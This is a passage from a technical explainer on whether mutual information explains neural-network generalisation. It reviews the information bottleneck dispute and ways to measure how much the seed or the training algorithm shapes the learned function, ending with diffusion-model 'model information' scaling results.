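Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, argued that ordinary training does something similar without being explicitly set up to do so. On their account, a network first fits the labels, and both quantities rise. In a second, longer phase, I(X; T) falls as the layers discard irrelevant details of the input, and this compression makes the network generalise. They attributed the compression to mini-batch noise. If they were right, I(X; T) would measure something that SGD contributes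 to generalisation.

### The original experiment

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used strings of 12 bits as inputs, giving 4,096 possible patterns, each with one of two labels. The network had five hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 tanh units and two outputs. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, they divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each unit's output fell into. A layer's state T is then a list of bin numbers, and one can run all 4,096 patterns through the network and count how often each list occurs. The input X determines the list, so H(T | X) = 0 and I(X; T) is the entropy of the list.

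They plotted each layer as a point in the "information plane", with I(X; T) on the horizontal axis and I(T; Y) on the vertical axis. During training, the points first moved up and to the right, then drifted left. When the network trained on only 5% of the patterns, the layers also lost information about the labels during the second phase, so even in this work compression did not always remove only irrelevant details.

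### How binning creates compression

Suppose a single unit computes tanh(wx), where x is −4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, so the input has an entropy of 3 bits. The table shows how much of this information remains after we sort the unit's output into 30 equal bins. It also shows the result for a ReLU unit, whose output we sort into 100 equal bins between 0 and its maximum of 12.

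| Weight w | tanh(wx) for x = 1, 2, 3, 4 | Binned information, tanh (bits) | Binned information, ReLU (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.29, 0.54, 0.72, 0.83 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.76, 0.96, 0.995, 0.999 | 1.81 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.995, then above 0.9999 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

At w = 0.01, all the positive inputs share one tanh bin and all the negative inputs share another, so you can work out only an input's sign from its bin. At w = 0.3, the eight outputs fall into eight different bins. At larger weights the unit saturates, meaning its outputs cluster near −1 and 1, and the measured information drops back to 1 bit. A network's weights usually grow during training, so the measured information rises and then falls.

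The tanh unit's eight outputs are all different at every non-zero weight, so the exact output always identifies the input, and the true information is 3 bits in every row. The ReLU unit turns all negative inputs into 0, which limits it to 2 bits, but its positive outputs spread further apart as the weight grows.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, found the same rise and fall in a tanh unit whose input follows a bell curve. With such continuous inputs, the true information is generally infinite, for the same reason as I(W; S) in the previous section. With the 4,096 patterns it is 12 bits, as long as no two patterns produce identical activations. When Saxe and colleagues used bins as fine as the computer's precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training, and only the last and smallest layers compressed, near the end.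 In another test they kept the bins coarse but spaced them evenly in wx instead of in tanh(wx), and most of the compression in the tanh network disappeared.

Researchers can also get a finite value by pretending that each unit's output contains noise, but the value is still arbitrary. For example, a linear network with two weights has hidden activity w₁x and output w₂w₁x. If x and the imaginary noise both have variance 1, the hidden layer's information about x is ½ log₂(1 + w₁²). This is 3.3 bits when w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, but 0.007 bits when w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 10. Both networks output exactly x, so they generalise equally well on any data.

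### Compression without generalisation, and the reverse

Saxe and colleagues also tested the theory in whole networks. When they replaced the tanh units in the original network with ReLUs, I(X; T) rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, but the network still generalised well. They also found no compression in the ReLU layers when they estimated the information with two other methods, one based on assumed noise and one on distances between activations.

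When they trained the tanh network on 30% of the patterns, it overfitted moderately but still compressed. They also trained linear networks, for which one can calculate the information exactly once the noise is specified. None of these compressed, but one generalised well and another overfitted badly. So a network can generalise well or badly whether or not it compresses.

Mini-batch noise was not needed for compression either. Gradient descent on all the examples at once produced much the same curves as SGD, with clear compression in the tanh networks. Saxe and colleagues also found a gap in the theoretical argument. Noise in SGD creates uncertainty about which weights a run will reach, whereas I(X; T) depends on how uncertain the input remains once the network's weights and activations are known. There is no general reason why more uncertainty about the weights should bring more uncertainty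 about the input.

Part of the original intuition held up. In a task with 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones, a linear network's information about the irrelevant inputs grew and then shrank. This happened while the network was still fitting the labels, not in a separate phase afterwards. The total information about the input kept rising, so measuring I(X; T) for the whole input would not have shown the decrease.

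### Information in untrained networks

In *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks*, Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues (2018) used a formula from statistical physics that gives the entropy of each layer in very wide networks with random weights. The formula avoids binning but assumes a little noise inside each unit.

They first applied it to untrained networks with two layers of 1,000 units, varying the size of the random weights from a tenth of the usual value to ten times it. With hardtanh units, which are linear between −1 and 1 and flat outside that range, I(X; T) rose and then fell as the weights got larger. With linear or ReLU units it only rose. A network with saturating units can therefore lose information about its input just because its weights are large, even if it has learned nothing. This loss doesn't depend on bins, since a little noise is enough to make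 saturated outputs hard to tell apart.

The formula requires the weight matrices to stay close to random during training. Gabrié and colleagues therefore wrote each hidden layer's matrix as a product of three matrices, kept the outer two fixed at random rotations, and trained only the diagonal matrix in the middle. They generated 500 correlated inputs from 100 hidden numbers. The network had to find the sign of the first hidden number, and the other 99 were irrelevant to the answer.

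In this task, a network with ReLU units did compress, with the information falling in every hidden layer after a short initial rise. The lack of compression that Saxe and colleagues reported is therefore not universal among ReLU networks either. But the compression was no stronger in deeper layers, and Gabrié and colleagues saw no clear link between it and generalisation.

### Changing only the starting weights

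The starting scale can decide whether training is lazy or rich, so a measure of what the training procedure contributes ought to respond to it in a meaningful way. Gabrié and colleagues trained three hardtanh networks on a similar task, with the same architecture and the same plain SGD. Only the variance of the starting weights differed. Here n is the number of inputs to a layer:

| Variance of the starting weights | Best training accuracy | Best test accuracy | Best test accuracy, second seed |
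|---|---|---|---|
| 4/n | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| 1/n | 99.4% | 99.37% | 99.33% |
| 1/(4n) | 97.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |

During training, I(X; T) only fell in one case, only rose in another, and did both in the third. The first two networks in the table had different curves, although their test accuracy was almost the same. I(X; T) rose in the network with the largest starting weights, which is surprising if saturation causes compression. A second run with a new seed showed the same patterns.

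The third network's test accuracy was about two percentage points lower, but its training accuracy was lower by the same amount, so it did not generalise worse. Both were probably lower because small starting weights slow training down. In all six runs, the best training and test accuracies were within half a point of each other, and this gap barely changed even though the information curves reversed direction.

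The starting weights affect I(X; T), but in this experiment the effect had little to do with how well the network generalised. The experiment covered only one synthetic task, with two seeds per setting and an unusual restriction on the weights. Gabrié and colleagues also did not check whether the first two networks made the same predictions, so the curves might reflect a difference between the learned functions that accuracy doesn't show.

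### Replies and better measurements

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby answered the criticism on OpenReview, where reviewers were discussing the paper by Saxe and colleagues. They wrote that Saxe and colleagues did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly, and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues responded by applying the two additional estimation methods, and still found no compression. In 2019, Noshad and colleagues tested the disputed ReLU example with another estimator and found both phases.

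In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld and colleagues (2019) avoided the problem of infinite information by adding noise to the network while it runs, not just when measuring it. They traced compression to clustering, in which the activations for different inputs move so close together that the noise makes them hard to tell apart. In the example with eight inputs, if the activations for the four positive inputs cluster this way, and those for the four negative inputs do too, the layer carries little information beyond the input's sign. This gives compression a geometric meaning, but the result doesn't transfer directly to ordinary networks without noise.

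Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, instead made the network itself discrete. Each unit could output only 256 different values, and the network used these rounded values during training. Because the rounding was part of the network, they could count its states and calculate the mutual information exactly. They trained on the original 12-bit task and repeated each experiment 50 times.

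| Layer | Tanh network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | Compression | Compression |
| Last hidden layer | Compression | No compression |
| Earlier hidden layers | Information almost constant | Little or no compression |

Both sides were partly right. Some of the compression in the tanh network was real, since there was no measurement error to produce it. But it extended through less of the network than the first experiment had suggested, and the hidden ReLU layers showed no compression.

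Lorenzen and colleagues also repeated the older measurements with 30, 100 and 256 bins and got markedly different curves for the same networks. With 30 bins, the ReLU network's estimated information about the label increased from one layer to a later one. The true information cannot increase this way, because a later layer gets all its information about the input from the earlier ones.

On MNIST, Lorenzen and colleagues found compression in a ReLU network that passed each image through a layer of two units, but this network reached only about 90% accuracy. Wider networks exceeded 95%, and nearly all their layers kept the maximum possible information throughout training, so there was almost no compression to measure, even with rounded outputs. The researchers conclude that the information bottleneck, when measured exactly, is of limited use for analysing practical networks.

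### Why information about the training set is also needed

A small I(X; T) also doesn't guarantee good generalisation, even when measured accurately. If T is the predicted label of the Inception network that memorised random labels for 50,000 photographs, I(X; T) is at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, because there are only ten classes. The same limit applies to the network trained on the true labels. If a small I(X; T) were enough, a bound of the usual form would put both networks' generalisation gaps at around √(2.3/50,000), or below 1%, ignoring constants. The gap of the network trained on random labels was about 90%.

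The missing part is how much the layers themselves depend on the training examples. In *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023) proved a bound that includes both. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the gap is at most of the order of

√( [I(X; T | Y) + I(V; S)] / n )

Here V is the learned weights up to the layer in question, S is the training data and n is the number of examples. The first term is the information the layer holds about the input once the label is known, which is the unnecessary part. The second is an I(W; S) term for the lower layers of the network. It would be zero if those layers had been fixed without using S, and the information in the layer is enough on its own only in that case.

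Kawaguchi and colleagues rigorously connected the information bottleneck to generalisation, but the connection is weaker than originally claimed. Reducing a layer's information about the input can control the generalisation gap, but it isn't necessary, and it can fail if the weights memorise the training set. The second term also has the difficulties described in the previous section, including infinite values for continuous weights.

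### Where the dispute stands

Empirical studies disagree. Of the 21 covered in a 2020 review by Geiger, cited by Lorenzen and colleagues, six observed compression, six did not, and nine had mixed results. One of the studies that did not observe it was by Shwartz-Ziv himself, who studied infinitely wide networks with Alemi in 2020. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2023 analysis that found both phases in the image network VGG16 on CIFAR-10.

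Recent papers generally accept the main objections but still use the framework. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges that compression depends on the activation function and that ReLU networks can generalise without compression, and it proposes a modified theory. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) lists as unsolved problems that mutual information is difficult to estimate and that some networks do not compress. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) applies the framework to large language models and describes their training as lossy compression, but also cites the evidence that generalisation may not require compression.

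The claim that compression generally causes generalisation has therefore failed, but compression might still help in particular networks. Researchers can also encourage compression by adding noise to a network and penalising I(X; T) in the loss, which Saxe and colleagues considered a promising use of the information bottleneck. Even if this penalty improves test accuracy, that would not explain why networks trained without it generalise.

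## Can mutual information measure the effect of the seed or of the algorithm itself?

The bounds and experiments in the last two sections concern information about the training data or the network's inputs. To study the training procedure itself, we can hold the architecture and the training data S fixed and let f be the function the trained network computes. Seed information is how much we learn about f from the random seed when we already know the procedure. Algorithm information is how much we learn about f from the choice of procedure when we don't know the seed.

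### Deriving the two quantities

By the definition of mutual information, the seed information of a training procedure A is

I(seed; f | S, A) = H(f | S, A) − H(f | seed, S, A)

If the seed fixes every random step, the last term is zero, and the seed information equals the entropy of the learned distribution P(f | S, A). If rounding effects in the hardware make each seed equally likely to produce either of two functions, the last term is 1 bit, and the seed information is 1 bit less than the entropy.

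Dividing seed information between the starting weights w₀ and the batch order o takes some care. With S and A fixed, the chain rule gives

I(w₀, o; f) = I(w₀; f) + I(o; f | w₀)

Suppose there are two sets of starting weights and two batch orders, each numbered 1 and 2, with all four combinations equally likely. The network learns one function when the numbers match and another when they don't. Knowing only the starting weights or only the batch order gives no information about f, but together they determine it, so the sum is 0 + 1 = 1 bit. The Transformers that Yang and Park trained on city geometry behaved somewhat like this.

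For algorithm information, let a fair coin choose between two procedures with learned distributions P₁ and P₂. Someone who doesn't see the coin faces the mixture M = ½P₁ + ½P₂, whose entropy is H(M). Someone who does see it faces P₁ or P₂, with an average entropy of ½H(P₁) + ½H(P₂). The difference is the algorithm information:

I(A; f | S) = H(M) − ½H(P₁) − ½H(P₂)

Statisticians call this quantity the Jensen–Shannon divergence between P₁ and P₂. Mutual information is symmetric, so it is also how much we learn about the coin by seeing f, which is at most 1 bit. It is 0 only if the two learned distributions are identical and 1 only if they have no function in common. Rearranging the formula splits the total uncertainty H(M) into the algorithm information and the average seed information.

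### Three cases

| Learned distributions | Algorithm information | Average seed information | Difference in test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure 1 always finds f₁ (5% error), procedure 2 always finds f₂ (15% error) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 10 points |
| Both procedures find f₁, f₂, f₃ and f₄ equally often | 0 bits | 2 bits | 0 points |
| Procedure 1 always finds f₁, procedure 2 always finds f₂, both with 5% error | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 points |

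In the top row, the mixture has an entropy of 1 bit and each learned distribution has an entropy of 0. In the middle row, all three entropies are 2 bits, so they cancel.

If the two error rates in the top row were swapped, the other procedure would be better, but the algorithm information would still be 1 bit. It would also be 1 bit if f₁ and f₂ differed on only one input in a million. The measure shows that the result depends on the procedure, but not which procedure is better or whether the difference matters.

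The two-weight model gives an exact example of the bottom row. From (0, 0), gradient descent ends at (0.8, 0.4) and Adam at (0.667, 0.667). If the true rule lies halfway between them, at (0.733, 0.533), the two models' errors on every input are equal in size and opposite in sign.

### When the seed hides the algorithm

If the starting weights of this model are random, the two learned distributions overlap. On average, gradient descent still predicts 0.4 on the new input (0, 1) and Adam 0.667, whatever the size of the starting weights. The algorithm information, however, depends strongly on that size:

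| Standard deviation of the starting weights | Difference in average prediction | Algorithm information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.267 | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 0.267 | 0.74 bits |
| 1 | 0.267 | 0.016 bits |

Larger starting weights make both optimisers' predictions vary so much between seeds that a single prediction gives little information about which optimiser produced it. Algorithm information therefore measures the effect of the optimiser relative to the variation between seeds.

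The prediction here can be any real number, so its entropy, and therefore the seed information, is infinite unless we round. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 1 and we round them to two decimals, gradient descent has about 8.5 bits of seed information, and each further decimal adds 3.3 bits. The algorithm information settles at 0.016 bits as we add decimals.

The result also changes if we know the seed. Gradient descent and Adam end at different points from almost any starting weights, so we can then tell from f which optimiser was used, and the algorithm information is 1 bit in every row. A comparison with matched seeds thus shows whether switching the optimiser changes the outcome of a particular run. The effect can be large even where the two learned distributions are identical, because the optimisers may reach the same functions equally often but from different seeds.

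### The sampling trap

For real networks, one has to estimate these quantities from repeated runs. The obvious method is to count how often each function appears and put those frequencies into the formulas.

Suppose someone trains 500 networks with each procedure, and all 1,000 learn different functions. The estimated entropy is log₂ 500, or 8.97 bits, for each procedure and log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits, for the mixture. The estimated algorithm information is therefore exactly 1 bit, the maximum. But the true value would be 0 if both procedures chose evenly from the same billion functions, and we should expect the same result in that case, because a thousand draws from a billion functions contain a repeat only about once in 2,000 attempts. The estimate of seed information would be too low, since its true value would be 29.9 bits.

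Neuroscientists face the same problem when they estimate how much nerve cell activity reveals about what an animal sees or does. One check is to shuffle the data, which destroys any real relationship. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* explains that the uncorrected estimate stays above zero even after shuffling and is larger for smaller samples. The simplest correction is to shuffle the data many times and subtract the average shuffled estimate from the original one.

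In the example with 1,000 different functions, shuffling which run belongs to which procedure again gives 1 bit, so the corrected estimate is 0. This is correct if the procedures are identical, but the estimate would also be 0 if they had no function in common, because all 1,000 functions would still be different. Without repeated functions, the estimate can't distinguish these two cases.

Corrections help with larger samples. In a simulation from *A toolbox for the fast information analysis*, the uncorrected estimate needed about 100 trials per possible response to become accurate, while two corrected estimates needed about 3. *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* found that the shuffle correction tends to subtract too much, because shuffling lowers the true information and the upward bias is larger when the true information is low.

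If we identify a network by its labels on ten test images from two classes, there are 1,024 possible functions. At the rates from that simulation, each procedure would need about 100,000 runs without a correction and about 3,000 with one.

We can avoid this problem by using the similarities between functions instead of treating every pair as either equal or different. For example, we can train a classifier to guess the procedure from a network's predictions, then test it on new runs. If the classifier is right with probability p, the algorithm information is at least 1 − h(p) bits, where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. An accuracy of 90% therefore implies at least 0.53 bits. If the procedures produce the same distribution of functions, no classifier can do better than chance on new runs, however many different functions there are.

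A single well-chosen input can serve as the classifier. If one procedure produces networks that accept the string ")(" in 90% of runs and the other in 10%, a network's answer on that string provides 0.53 bits of information about which procedure produced it. A few hundred runs are enough to establish this.

### Coarser measures

A simpler measure is how often two networks disagree on a test input. Suppose there are two classes, and the shares of runs that label a given input positive are q₁ and q₂ for the two procedures. Two runs of procedure 1 disagree with probability 2q₁(1 − q₁), and likewise for procedure 2. One run of each disagrees with probability q₁(1 − q₂) + q₂(1 − q₁). Subtracting the average disagreement within the procedures from the disagreement between them leaves

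(q₁ − q₂)²

Averaged over the test inputs, this is the extra disagreement that the choice of procedure causes beyond what the seeds cause. Estimating it takes far fewer runs than estimating mutual information, because it involves only one share per input and procedure. But it can miss differences in how the answers to different inputs are related. If procedure 1 always gives two inputs the same label, procedure 2 always gives them opposite labels, and each input is equally likely to get either label, then q₁ = q₂ = ½ for both inputs. The extra disagreement is therefore zero, although the algorithm information is 1 bit.

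Cortesi and colleagues used a related measure for their volatility forecasts. They defined the distance between two networks as the root-mean-square difference between their forecasts, then divided the average distance between runs of different optimisers by the average distance between runs of the same one. This ratio does detect differences in how the answers combine. Apart from sampling error, it is at least 1, by a standard inequality for such distances, and it equals 1 only if the two optimisers produce the same distribution of forecasts.

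With 13 runs of each optimiser and unmatched seeds, the results for Adam and Muon were:

| Network | Distance between two Adam runs | Distance between two Muon runs | Distance between one run of each | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.0400 | 0.0119 | 0.0539 | 2.08 |
| Convolutional | 0.0475 | 0.0364 | 0.0580 | 1.38 |
| Recurrent | 0.0477 | 0.0519 | 0.0693 | 1.39 |
| Transformer | 0.0461 | 0.0505 | 0.0545 | 1.13 |

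All four 95% intervals exclude 1, though the Transformer's only just does, so the choice between Adam and Muon changed the learned distribution for every architecture. The fully connected network's ratio of 2.08 is high partly because its Muon runs were so alike. Dividing by only the distance between two Adam runs gives 1.35. The recurrent network showed no detectable difference between Adam and SGD, since the interval included 1.

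Comparing average test error takes little data and shows which procedure is better, but it can miss other differences between procedures. In the fully connected network, Muon's average error was only about 0.3% higher than Adam's, but the ratio of distances was the largest of the four.

When a few functions recur often, one can compare the learned distributions directly, as Mingard and colleagues did for their fully connected network on MNIST. The distributions for Adam and Adagrad were very similar, as were those for RMSProp and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other. Adam with batches of 32 also produced a distribution very similar to that of RMSProp with batches of 128. The algorithm information between Adam and RMSProp therefore depends on the batch size and other settings used for each.

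### Information shared between layers

Two networks can compute the same function in different ways, and none of these measures would detect the difference. A team of three at SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, tried to measure such differences using mutual information during a short research sprint.

Mutual information is defined for random quantities, and two particular trained networks are fixed. The team therefore concluded that their initial idea of measuring the mutual information between two such networks either made no sense or would require training billions of networks on trillions of tasks. They decided to compare the networks' layers instead, with a random input as the source of randomness.

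The inputs were the 32 possible strings of five bits. In the simple task, the right answer was the first bit. In the complex task, it was a random bit, chosen once for each string. The team trained 20 networks on each task. For a layer x in one network and a layer y in another, they calculated

I(x; y)/H(x, y)

where H(x, y) is the joint entropy of the two layers' activations. The ratio is 1 if each layer's state determines the other's. They treated two activation patterns as the same state if the average difference per unit was below 0.00001.

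The team expected networks trained on the complex task to resemble one another more, because there are fewer ways to memorise a table than to copy a bit. The final layers of the complex-task networks did seem to share slightly more information, perhaps a few bits on average. But the plots for that task were messier, which the team read as possible evidence against their theory. Networks trained on the simple task seemed able to discard more information about the input.

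The team put little weight on these results. They wrote that they had tested a proxy for their theory using a proxy for its prediction, and that the results reflected their choice of experiment more than the theory. One member called the similarity measure arbitrary and noted that the team had chosen, more or less at random, the loss at which training counted as finished, although this choice might matter a great deal. Their overall score for two networks, an average over all pairs of layers, did not reach its maximum when they compared a network with itself.

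A more basic problem is that a high ratio may show only that both layers still distinguish the inputs. Any layer whose activations differ for all 32 inputs has an entropy of 5 bits, and any two such layers have a ratio of 1, even if one belongs to an untrained network. The ratio also doesn't measure how much the seed determined, because the randomness comes from the input.

### What a generated image reveals about its model

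A more successful measure comes from research on diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (Pai, Stančević and colleagues, 2026) defines model information as the mutual information between a trained model and one image it generates, or how much we can learn from the image about which model made it. If models trained on different data sets all generate the same distribution of images, the model information is zero. If each model reproduces its own training images, a single image is enough to identify the model, and the information can be infinite. Pai and colleagues keep it finite by adding a little noise to the image.

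The calculation resembles the one for algorithm information, with many possible models in place of two procedures and an image in place of a function. It avoids counting by using the score, which is the direction in which a small change would make a noisy image more probable. A diffusion model learns to estimate this direction anyway. As noise covers an image, the image reveals less and less about its model, and the rate of loss depends on how far the model's score is from the score of the mixture of all possible models. Adding up over noise levels t gives

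I(model; image) = ½ ∫ g(t)² E‖s_model − s_mixture‖² dt

where s stands for the score, E for an average over noisy images from the models, and g(t) for how fast the process adds noise.

For each combination of network size and training-set size, the procedure was as follows:

1. Train four models, each on its own random selection of images.
2. Use two of them as reference models, whose mixture stands in for the mixture of all possible models.
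3. Generate images with the other two and add noise at 25 levels.
4. At each level, compare the score of the model that made the image with the mixture's score. The latter is an average of the reference models' scores, weighted by how probable each of them makes the noisy image.
5. Add up the squared differences over all levels.

If the same K models formed the mixture and generated the images, the estimate could never exceed ln K nats, just as two procedures can't give more than 1 bit. With separate models, the estimate is too high on average, by an amount that shrinks as reference models are added. Four reference models seem to be enough in practice, since estimates from four were on average 7% higher than estimates from ten on Fashion-MNIST.

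Pai and colleagues trained networks of four sizes on between 10 and 100,000 ImageNet images. For the largest, with 83 million weights, they found:

| Training images | Model information (nats) | Generated images that copy a training image |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74,700 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 14,200 | 0.4% |
| 4,000 | 1,098 | 0% |
| 100,000 | 240 | 0% |

They fitted one formula with nine adjustable constants to all 48 combinations. Its main term is nearly flat while the models memorise, falls steeply as memorisation ends, and then shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of training images. A second term, the residual, doesn't depend on N. After fitting the formula to only the three smaller network sizes, they predicted 235 nats for the largest network when trained on 250,000 images, and measured 221.

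The residual is where the seed comes in. The chain rule splits model information into two parts:

I(model; image) = I(data set; image) + I(model; image | data set)

The last term is the variation between runs on the same data. To check the residual, Pai and colleagues trained several models on the full set of 1.27 million images, changing only the seed. The estimate for the largest network was 218 nats, about 0.3% of the maximum. In all their experiments on four image collections, the estimate stayed below 1% of the maximum.

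Model information therefore mainly measures dependence on the data set when the training set is small. With 100,000 images, that dependence accounts for only a small part of it, because 218 of the 240 nats would remain even if all the models had trained on the same data.

The 218 nats also combine the effect of the seed with the error from using only two reference models and errors at the lowest noise levels, which the networks rarely saw in training. The formula assumes that the residual is the same for every training-set size, but Pai and colleagues measured it only on the full data set. Seeds might matter more or less for a model trained on 1,000 images. Pai and colleagues leave open how much the starting weights and the optimiser each contribute. Training several models on the same small data set with different seeds would be a direct way to start answering that question.
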